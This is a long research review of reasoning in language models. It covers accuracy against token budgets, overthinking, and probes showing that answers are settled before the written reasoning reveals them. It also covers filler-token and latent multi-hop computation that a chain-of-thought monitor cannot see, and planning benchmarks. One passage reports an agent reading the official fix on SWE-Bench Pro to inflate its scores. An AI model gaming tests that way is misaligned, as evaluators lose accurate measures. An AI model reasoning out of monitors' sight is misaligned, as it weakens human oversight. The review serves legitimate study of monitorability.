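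*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports the widely repeated finding that accuracy consistently rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines. But some of the evidence for the decline comes from sorting runs by length, and long runs are disproportionately on hard questions. The longest runs also include many that were cut off by the token limit. In Zhou and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for each additional 512 tokens, but by only 2.4 points when they excluded runs that had hit the limit. *Concise-9B* (2026), which describes a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to reason more briefly, reports that longer runs were less often correct on most tests, but that raising the limit improved accuracy in the same models because it let long runs finish.

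### The first step and the plateau

In commercial models, turning reasoning on often affects accuracy much more than raising the token limit. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) tested models on ten multiple-choice datasets with reasoning off and with limits of 1,024 tokens (low) and 8,192 tokens (medium). GPT-5.4 scored 61.2% with reasoning off, 73.4% at low and 73.9% at medium. Across four model families, the eightfold increase in the limit from low to medium added 0.5 to 2.1 points.

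The plateau is weaker evidence about long reasoning than it seems, because the models used little of the larger allowance. At the medium budget, they averaged between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of the limit. Few runs reached the limit, so raising it couldn't change accuracy much.

Claude Sonnet 4 improved only between the low and medium settings, which doesn't fit the pattern of a large step followed by a plateau. It scored 68.1% both with reasoning off and at low, where it used an average of 406 reasoning tokens per question, then gained 2.1 points to reach 70.2% at medium. GPT-5.4's accuracy was almost flat over that range. Preet and colleagues confirmed that neither model produced hidden reasoning tokens in the "off" condition. But they asked for a bare answer without forcing one, so visible working in some replies may account for part of the difference between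 the two models.

Sun and colleagues tested newer models at different effort settings. On the 2026 AIME, with ten attempts at each of 30 problems, six of their eight models scored as follows.

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
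| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 86.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Inkling | 25.7% | 77.7% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.0% | 96.3% | not offered | 97.3% | 95.3% |

Five of the six models again gain the most accuracy from the first increase in reasoning effort. Accuracy then levels off, partly because there is little room left to improve. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Sol had only 3.3 points left to gain. GPT-5.6 Terra gained only 7.3 points between the low and highest settings, but its error rate fell from 10.3% to 3.0%, which could matter a lot to someone relying on its answers.

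Claude Sonnet 5 did better with reasoning off than at low effort, both here and on GPQA Diamond. The prompt did not force a bare answer, so the model may have written out its working even with reasoning off, which makes the "none" scores a poor estimate of A(0). The result is therefore unlikely to mean that a little reasoning hurts accuracy.

How soon accuracy levels off depends on the questions as well as the model. Both *Concise-9B* and the model it was trained from kept improving past 32,000 tokens on a set of hard problems, but their accuracy levelled off on easier ones. Even these token limits are far below the million-token budgets that evaluators now give agents.

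Accuracy can also rise with effort even when the reasoning is no better. On SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to fix problems in real software projects, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.4% of a 44-task sample at low effort and 77.3% at extra-high effort. The project histories supplied with the tasks sometimes contained the official fix, which the agent read on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. When Sun and colleagues removed the histories and restricted internet access, the agent solved 59.1% at both settings. The sample is small, but most or all of the apparent benefit of extra effort seems to have come from reading the official fix.

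### Rankings that change with the budget

Which model is more accurate can depend on the budget, because one model's accuracy may start high and level off early while another's starts low and keeps rising. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open-weight models at seven hard limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens and marked unfinished replies wrong. On GSM8K with 256 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B led with 62.4%, ahead of gpt-oss-20b with about 48% and Qwen3-32B with 7.7%. With 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b scored 94.8%, Qwen3-32B 91.5% and Llama 77.6%.

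The top-scoring model also changed on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, though the lead at 4,096 tokens was too small to be statistically reliable on either benchmark. With 512 tokens, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored highest on GPQA Diamond at 21.2%. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the ranking at that limit mostly reflects which models finish their replies.

The researchers tried to remove this effect by comparing the models only on questions that all four had finished. At 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b still led on GSM8K, with 95.9% to Qwen3-32B's 93.2%, and on the 71 remaining GPQA questions, with 85.9% to 64.8%. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b led when all questions counted, but Qwen3-32B led on those that every model had finished, so gpt-oss-20b's overall lead came from finishing more often.

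This control supports two of the rankings at the largest limit. It doesn't show that the models rank differently on finished answers at small limits than at large ones, because at small limits there are too few questions that all four models finished. The reversals still apply to anyone who has to impose a hard limit, but they are weak evidence that one model reasons better briefly and another at length.

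The accuracy curves of the two 9-billion-parameter models also cross. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, *Concise-9B* solved 27 more of the hard problems than the model it was trained from. At 32,000 tokens they were level, and without a limit the original was ahead. A developer who tested only at 8,000 tokens would conclude that shortening the reasoning had only improved the model.

### Correct answers lost to longer reasoning

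A model can reach the right answer, keep reasoning and end with a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls this harmful overthinking and distinguishes it from verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but doesn't change the answer. Much long reasoning may be verbose overthinking, since a model can reach its final answer well before it stops writing. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) also reports that extended reasoning is associated with models abandoning correct answers. To tell whether the extra reasoning causes this, an evaluator has to know how often answers would change without it.

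Guedes de Souza and Panisson count a question as lost if a model got it right at one token limit and wrong at a larger one. After they excluded truncated replies, this still happened on roughly 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and test, and they conclude that overthinking is a genuine failure of reasoning. Their experiment can't support that conclusion. The prompts did not mention the limit, and the software always picked the most likely token, so a reply that finishes within 512 tokens should be identical when the limit is 4,096. Something other than the limit must have changed the answers, most likely the small variations that hosted models show between identical requests. Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers ran through three hosting companies, accounts for 712 of the 1,193 pairs of finished replies that went from right to wrong.

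Chance also explains many of the losses, where a model solves a task at one effort setting but fails it at a higher one. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol once per setting on each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. It solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high, losing eight and gaining five. If a model solves a task with probability p at both settings, the probability of a loss is p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is one half. On a separate set of software tasks, with four runs per setting, the researchers found losses at rates comparable to chance, so they don't treat the losses as evidence that higher effort makes a task harder to solve.

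Zhou and colleagues designed a better test. At any point t in a run, let πₜ be the probability that a forced answer would be correct, and Φₜ the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. The expected gain in accuracy from stopping is πₜ − Φₜ. Tools that only predict whether a run will end correctly estimate Φₜ, which isn't enough to decide when to stop. Two runs may each have a 50% chance of ending correctly while their current answers have a 75% and a 25% chance of being right. It would be better to stop the first and continue the second. Watching Φₜ over time doesn't help either, because

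E[Φₜ₊₁ | everything written up to t] = Φₜ.

An accurate forecast already allows for any harm that continuing will do, so on average it doesn't move as the harm occurs.

To measure the effect of further reasoning directly, researchers found 379 points at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have answered correctly if stopped, and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell from 100% to 96.4%. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the points, and the losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original run had ended wrong, new continuations kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% at the other points.

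Those figures cover only questions that the model already had right, and continuing to reason also corrects wrong answers. To find the maximum overall gain from early stopping, Zhou and colleagues used the answer key to stop each run at its best point. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter one. None of the practical stopping rules they tested improved accuracy while saving tokens. For these models on competition mathematics, then, continued reasoning that goes wrong lowers accuracy by about two points. Strict scoring of unfinished replies lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 14 points at 2,048 tokens and by over 40 at 512. The models and tests differ, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that most of the harm attributed to reasoning budgets comes from truncation or selection. Nobody has repeated Zhou and colleagues'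 test on the largest models.

Their other experiment shows that a forced answer can also be misleading. At 90 points in the reasoning where the model had the right answer, they inserted a false remark that it had made an error, along with a wrong result. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, almost the same as without the remark (94.4%). A low score at one stopping point may therefore reflect a mistaken idea that the model is still checking.

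Longer reasoning reduces accuracy more when the evaluator prevents the model from stopping. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) examined a method that replaces the model's end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as the output became repetitive. A curve extended this way includes results from reasoning that the model would not have produced by itself.

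Extended reasoning may hurt accuracy more on some kinds of question than on mathematics. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 short questions with a misleading obvious answer, such as whether to walk or drive to return a hired car to an agency across the street. Extended reasoning raised overall accuracy from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4, but the effect varied across the 20 categories. On questions about what a speaker really means, Claude improved by 33.3 percentage points and GPT-5.4 by 26.7. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on everyday physics, and Claude lost 20.0 on questions that depend on the scope of a phrase.

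Tang suggests that further reasoning led the models to abandon initially correct answers. The evidence is thin because each category has only five questions. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its total of 300 responses per model implies three. The reported percentages also fit three runs, which would make the 26.7-point loss a net change of four responses out of 15. With 20 categories and two models, a few drops of that size could easily occur by chance.

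### Sharing one budget among several questions

When several questions share one budget, instead of each having its own, a model also has to decide which are worth attempting and when to give up. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. Each problem had a stated point value, and each exam had a single token budget. The prompt told the model to maximise its total score and let it choose the order of the problems and how to divide its effort among them.

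The models mostly worked through the problems in the order given. The correlation between a problem's position and when the model worked on it averaged 0.68. Later problems also got fewer tokens, especially in longer exams. Point values hardly mattered, with an average correlation between value and effort of at most 0.11. In the 20-problem exams, the models did no reasoning on 44% to 69% of the problems.

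They were also slow to abandon problems they couldn't solve. In one set of ten-problem exams, they spent 32% of all reasoning tokens on problems that the same model got wrong even with up to 40,960 tokens for that problem alone. The two strongest models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, scored 16 to 19 points lower when the hardest problems came first and were worth the least than when the same problems appeared in the opposite order. Skipping to the easy, valuable problems at the end would have been a better strategy.

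Telling the models to plan how they used their reasoning budget helped them reach more problems. In the 20-problem exams, the five smaller models made a substantial attempt at 54% of the problems with this instruction, compared with 40% without it. The instruction did not make them favour the more valuable problems. Qwen3-14B responded to announced limits in much the same way. A request for brevity shortened its reasoning, but the stated number made no difference.

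Fan and colleagues also compared the shared budget with an equal split, in which the model saw each problem separately, with the same number of tokens for each. With five problems, models scored an average of 2.6 points higher when sharing. With ten there was almost no difference, and with 20 all seven models did worse when sharing, by an average of 5.0 points. Part of that loss may come from interference between the 20 problems in one prompt, which the equal split avoided.

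## How closely the written reasoning tracks the computation

The reasoning gap measures how much accuracy a model gains by writing out its reasoning, but not when in the text it reaches its answer. A model may settle on an answer early, so that most of the later text makes no difference. It may also work on a problem while the text contains nothing about it. In either case, a reader of the chain of thought would be mistaken about where the answer came from.

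### Finding the answer before the text reveals it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every token. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The probes predicted the model's final answer to a multiple-choice question from its activations up to some point in the reasoning. Probes that used the activations of a single token performed near chance. The successful ones combined the activations of all the tokens so far and learned which tokens to weight most heavily.

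Boppana and colleagues compared the probes with forced answers and with a monitor, a second language model. The monitor read the reasoning so far and either named the option the reasoning pointed to or replied that it was too early to tell. If a probe can predict the answer well before the monitor can, the reasoning model is still writing as if undecided when its activations already indicate its choice. They call this performative reasoning.

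The written reasoning often lagged behind the computation on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a four-option knowledge test covering 57 subjects. Probes and forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On 215 of 522 questions, the probe for R1 had at least 90% confidence from the first step to the end. When one question asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe had over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

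On the harder GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over a run, where zero means they rose together. For R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, so on the harder test its activations came to indicate the answer at about the same rate as its text did. The two tests differed less for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227, and even on the harder one its text indicated the answer noticeably later than its activations did.

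Whether a question needs written reasoning also depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The small model needed written reasoning for the same questions that R1 could mostly settle at once.

High probe confidence may reflect a strong first guess rather than a final decision. On an MMLU-Redux question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose as R1 went through the options. Then R1 noted the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. The model backtracked or reconsidered about twice as often per step in runs where the probe's confidence did not stay high throughout as in runs where it did (0.045 against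 0.020), which suggests that these turns in the text usually reflect real uncertainty. However, the researchers found that neither the turns in the text nor the shifts in the probe consistently came first.

Software can stop the model once a probe shows that the answer is settled. In their summary, Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. Their detailed results for R1 show savings of 68% and 50%, with 97% of the original accuracy kept on each test. The savings depend on the probe confidence required to stop the run, so neither pair of figures is a fixed measure of wasted text. The 50% saving on GPQA Diamond also shows that a model can need its reasoning on a hard test and still write a great deal after its answer is settled.

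### How much text follows the decision

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect without probes, by forcing Qwen3 models to answer after every sentence of reasoning. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, problems with numeric answers, choosing a software tool and writing a search query. Averaged over these tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote 760 more tokens after the last change. Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2%. Some of the 760 tokens are hard to save because it's impossible to be sure, while the model is still reasoning, that its answer won't change again.

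The average combines tasks with very different results. Answers almost never changed when the model was choosing a tool, but they changed on about half of the multiple-choice questions. The reasoning gap can't exceed the share of questions on which the final answer differs from the quick one. If reasoning changes the answer on 5% of questions, it can't raise accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

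In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) report that 52% to 88% of reasoning tokens come after the correct answer is recoverable. They cut each run at every tenth of its length and let the model continue freely eight times from each cut. They counted an answer as recoverable if at least six or seven of the eight continuations were correct, depending on the model. They also made the model answer immediately at each cut. For Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, 70% of the MATH-500 problems were recoverable after a tenth of the run, but only 34% of the forced answers were correct. Wang and Zhu conclude that the model has the answer before it can state it.

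Free continuations estimate the chance that a run will end correctly, which Zhou and colleagues called Φ. Wang and Zhu take a high Φ as evidence that the computation is finished. That doesn't follow, because a free continuation can include the rest of the reasoning. The same model solved 82% of these problems when it started from nothing, so by this measure most of them were probably recoverable before it wrote anything.

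One of Wang and Zhu's examples suggests that the model did not yet have the answer early in its reasoning. For f(x) = 2ˣ, a problem asked for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), which is 256. When forced to answer after a tenth of its reasoning, the model gave 4, the value after two of the four applications of f. All eight continuations gave 256, as one would expect if the model went on to apply f twice more and take the root. Wang and Zhu also replaced 30% of the early text with random tokens and found that the continuations lost only 2.8 points. They conclude that the answer is deeply embedded, but a model that could still solve the problem from the question would give the same result.

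Their experiment does show that forced answers depend on how the evaluator forces them. Across five ways of opening the answer, the difference between continuations and forced answers ranged from 39 to 94 points. Unfinished reasoning can't explain that range, since the reasoning was the same each time. Forced answers can therefore misplace the point at which a model settles on an answer, so Datta and colleagues' figure of 760 tokens is also a rough estimate. The probes are better evidence of early settling because they don't interrupt the model, and forced answers on MMLU-Redux agreed with them.

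### Computation over text with no content

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, carry no information about the problem, but they can still give a model room to compute. At each added position, attention can collect information from the question and earlier filler, and the layers can process it. The position that produces the answer can then use all these results. Repeating the question adds positions too. Because each word can draw only on what came before it, repetition also lets the early words of the second copy take account of the whole question.

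Computation over fixed filler tokens is mostly parallel because filler, unlike a written step, carries no intermediate result back to the first layer. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to measure this limit, using the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something readable, such as a written token.

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports many results, including the rise from 45% to 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 on competition problems with either filler or repeated questions. He also tested models on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, where the gains were about twice as large. The table shows six of his models. The arithmetic tests used a count to 100 as filler or showed the question ten times, while the competition tests used a count to 300 or showed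 the question five times.

| Model | Arithmetic: plain | Filler | Repeats | Competition: plain | Filler | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% | 46.1–47.1% | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 14.2% | 13.5% | 20.9% | 20.4% | 20.3% |
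| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 12.7% | 13.0% | 24.5% | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |

Neither method produced a measurable gain in the last three models or in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5.2 gained much more from repeats than from filler, and weaker models generally did better with repeats. More filler helped only up to a point. On competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 49.0% with a count to 30, 51.5% with a count to 1,000 and 50.2% with a count to 3,000.

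Gemini 3 Pro's fall from 53.2% to 31.8% on arithmetic with filler is the exception. The model gained 15 points on arithmetic from repeated questions and 7 on competition problems from filler, so it can evidently use extra tokens. The fall may come from the scoring. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off, and in his later experiments Greenblatt counted any reply that included reasoning as wrong. He found that some amounts of filler made such replies much more common. If the same thing happened here, the score fell because more replies included reasoning, and the model's arithmetic may have been no worse.

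Newer models vary just as much. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with a count to 100 as filler before the answer. Opus 4.5 again gained about 11 points on arithmetic, and gained 10 on four-digit multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but lost 1.8 on arithmetic, while GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-397B had no clear gain on either. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on arithmetic without filler, so it had almost no room to improve.

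The largest gain in their results, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is inflated. The researchers discarded replies that contained written reasoning, which removed about 90% of Opus 4.6's replies when they asked it to write the filler itself. The remaining replies were probably to easier problems. With Opus 4.5, the researchers could prevent written reasoning by supplying the start of the answer, but the interface for Opus 4.6 doesn't allow this.

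A model that gains little from filler on one task may gain a lot on another. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems only from 16.7% to 18.0%. In *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), filler raised the same model's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations in which each variable depends on another.

### Combining remembered facts

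In arithmetic problems, the prompt supplies all the numbers. A harder test of unwritten reasoning requires the model to recall one fact and use it to look up another. For example, to answer "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?", the model has to recall that he died at 86 and then find element 86, without writing the number down.

A right answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps, since it may have seen the two facts together in training. To rule this out, researchers can train a model on invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained this way failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was real. Models seem to handle facts from later training differently from those they learned originally, so the failure may not apply to ordinary knowledge.

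Greenblatt returned to real facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, published in January 2026. He linked facts that are unlikely to appear together, such as atomic numbers, ages at death, Nobel and Oscar winners, and the order in which US states joined the union. He also chose question types for which always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46% of questions that chained two facts and 18% of those that chained three. With a count to 300 as filler, it answered 60% and 34%. Filler raised Claude Opus 4's score from 17% to 31% on two facts, but only from 5% to 7% on three. GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two facts and 3.9% on three. On chains of four facts, every model was at or near chance.

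Gemini may have done some hidden reasoning before answering. Greenblatt had to start the answer for the model and rely on the hosting service to return any reasoning it did. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Raising the 20-token limit on replies made little difference, but it probably would have if the model had been reasoning out of view. The near-chance scores on four-fact questions are also evidence against hidden reasoning, because Opus 4.5 got over 95% of such questions right when it could reason.

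The difficulty depends heavily on whether the steps have to happen in order. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to add two remembered numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death, it got 85.7% right. It got only 7.3% right when it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The two sets of questions drew on slightly different facts, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop. A network can recall two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has added them, so the recall, addition and lookup all have to fit in sequence into the same fixed number of layers.

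Recalling facts seems to use more of those layers than finding them in the prompt. Greenblatt put tables of the facts into the prompt, so that each step only required matching text, and repeated the tables along with the question. Opus 4.5 then answered every two- and three-step question correctly and over 75% of the four-step ones.

### More computation, or a different response to the prompt?

Filler might also help by signaling that the question is hard or that the answer has to be right, rather than by giving the model room to compute. Models are sensitive to such cues, but Greenblatt found that announcing a count and then leaving it out gained almost nothing, which counts against this explanation. He also removed the sentence explaining the filler, and Opus 4.5 still scored 50.4%. When he described the filler as "distractor tokens", it scored 51.1%, the same as with the original wording.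 Baherwani and colleagues likewise found that removing the explanation made no difference on multiplication.

Moving the filler before the question is a stronger test. A cue should work in either position, but filler can't help process a question that comes after it, because attention only brings information from earlier positions. On multiplication, Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points with the word "pause" repeated after the question and 1.6 with it repeated before. On arithmetic, it gained 6.7 points with the filler after the question and lost 1.6 with it before. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler before the question in the tasks they studied.

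*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, in which meaningless tokens rescale and shift the activations of the meaningful ones, making key information easier to use. Filler can affect only what comes after it, so this explanation fits filler placed before the question better than filler placed after it. Filler after the question could still act this way on the few tokens that introduce the answer.

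Baherwani and colleagues found some support for an explanation of this kind in Qwen3-235B. A count used as filler raised its accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9% when the prompt had no solved examples. When they blocked the filler positions from receiving any information from the text before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%, so almost the whole gain remained. The model can't have used those positions to work on the question, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the answer position divided its attention.

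In DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, however, filler positions hold results specific to the question. Brauer and colleagues gave the models problems such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and translated the activations at each filler position into the token they most resembled. The first number tended to appear early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, both numbers were still present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

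A model's activations can contain a number that the model doesn't use. To test for this, the researchers took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and replaced DeepSeek V3's activations at the filler positions in one run with those from the other. The other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. For systems of equations, the other answer rose from 236th to 15th, and the model gave it 6.4% of the time. These low percentages are unsurprising, because the answer position can still draw on the original question directly.

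These experiments rule out the wording of the prompt as the main cause of Opus 4.5's gain from filler, and they show that some models compute over filler. The Qwen result shows that not every gain from filler comes from such computation. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the copying experiment on Opus 4.5, because it requires access to the activations. The cause matters less to an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do without writing out its reasoning, because a higher score counts however the filler produced it.

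### What a small or a large gap implies

A small gap means different things at high and low accuracy. If a model scores 90% when it answers immediately and 92% with reasoning, it can solve nearly all of those problems without writing anything out, and its reasoning may be largely performative, as R1's often was on MMLU-Redux. A monitor that reads the text would then learn little about how the model chose its answers. If the scores are 10% and 12%, the written reasoning isn't helping much, and the small gap is no sign of hidden ability.

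A large gap is evidence that the model needs to write out its reasoning, but only if the gap stays large when the evaluator adds filler or repeats the question. With either change, about 87% of Opus 4.5's gap on the competition problems remained, so most of its gain from reasoning came from something else. The most likely source is intermediate results that the model writes down and then uses, which a monitor has at least a chance of seeing.

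This dependence is an average over questions. Opus 4.5 got nearly half of the same problems right when it answered immediately, so its written reasoning may add nothing on many of them. A large gap also shows only that the model does worse without the text, not that the text means what it appears to mean.

A large gap also doesn't show that a model needs to write at length. With reasoning, Opus 4.5 got over 95% of the two-fact questions right. Without reasoning, it scored below Opus 4's 31% even with filler or repeats, a gap of more than 60 points. Yet for the question about Tesla, the model has to write down only one intermediate result, the number 86.

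## How tests measure long multi-step planning

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Many useful tasks need hundreds of intermediate results, each depending on earlier ones. To test this kind of planning, researchers use puzzles in which every step is easy and only the number of steps grows.

### How a planning test works

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on problems adapted from a competition for planning software. In one kind, Blocksworld, the model has to plan how to move blocks one at a time to build given stacks. The prompt lists the allowed actions and the conditions for each, then describes a starting arrangement and a goal. In one example, a red block stands on a blue one, a yellow block stands on an orange one, and the orange block has to end up on the red one. Four actions are enough.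 GPT-4's plan used six because it first moved the red block to the table unnecessarily, but the plan still reached the goal, so it counted as correct.

A program can check a long multi-step plan by carrying out its actions in order. It rejects the plan if an action is impossible at that point or if the goal isn't met after the last action. Any valid plan passes, so the evaluator doesn't need an answer key listing every solution. Grading by a language model is less dependable. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same GPT-5.4 plans three times. The scores on seven tasks varied by 6.8 points on average, and by 12 points on one of them.

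PlanBench also includes versions of its problems that replace the usual names with misleading words or random strings. The logic is the same, so a model that solves only the original versions probably relies on familiar words.

Evaluators set the number of steps a problem requires by changing its size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. *R-Horizon* instead builds long tests by linking existing problems so that they depend on one another.

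### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, and a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

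H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, the task can be 693 steps long for the same chance of success, and at 99.99% it can be 6,931. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single steps, although it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. In each turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, without written reasoning. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without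 a mistake in less than half of its attempts. A constant accuracy would have to be at most 95.5% per turn to produce that result, and the model started well above that, so its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers in the conversation, making a chosen share of them wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models of over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at that point, so their main problem was their own earlier mistakes rather than the length of the conversation. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were not affected by earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

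The formula is too optimistic when one error makes others more likely, and too pessimistic when a model can notice a mistake and recover. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, points out that 99.99% accuracy per token would give less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. Yet reasoning of that length often ends in a correct answer, because models can correct many of their mistakes. For instance, the models that Zhou and colleagues studied recovered from nearly all the false remarks inserted into their reasoning when they could continue.

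### LongCoT

*LongCoT* (2026) contains 2,500 problems that experts designed in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem has a short statement and a checkable answer, but solving it requires a long series of easy steps that depend on one another, which takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Both models have since had several successors, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

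According to *LongCoT*, leading models can manage each step separately, so their failures reflect a weakness in long reasoning. That is probably right, but the models could be making occasional slips without losing track of the overall structure. If a problem had 100 steps in a row, a model with 97.7% accuracy per step would seem to manage every step but would score only 9.8%.

Such a hard test also limits how large the reasoning gap can be. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the gap can't exceed the score with reasoning, which is 9.8 points for GPT-5.2. Very hard tests can therefore understate the benefit of reasoning, as saturated tests can.

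The length at which models begin to fail varies widely. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses simplified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares, and reports that performance consistently worsens once a solution needs more than 25 moves. On the hardest SokoBench puzzles, which have corridor lengths of 90 to 100, La Malfa and colleagues measured scores of 34% for GPT-5 and 76% for Gemini 3 Flash.

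### How far ahead models plan internally

A model could choose a route to the answer before writing it down, or work out each step as it comes. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for advance planning in the model's activations with a probe called Tele-Lens. For each layer, they trained a small network to transform the activations at one token of the reasoning and pass them to the model's own output stage, which produces the token probabilities. Separate versions predicted the final answer and the next eight tokens. A third version predicted the total length of the reasoning, using a simple numerical output instead of the model's output stage.

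The researchers applied the probes to two models across 12 tasks. One was Qwen3-32B, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning, so that its reasoning would be short and decisive and any planning would be easier to see.

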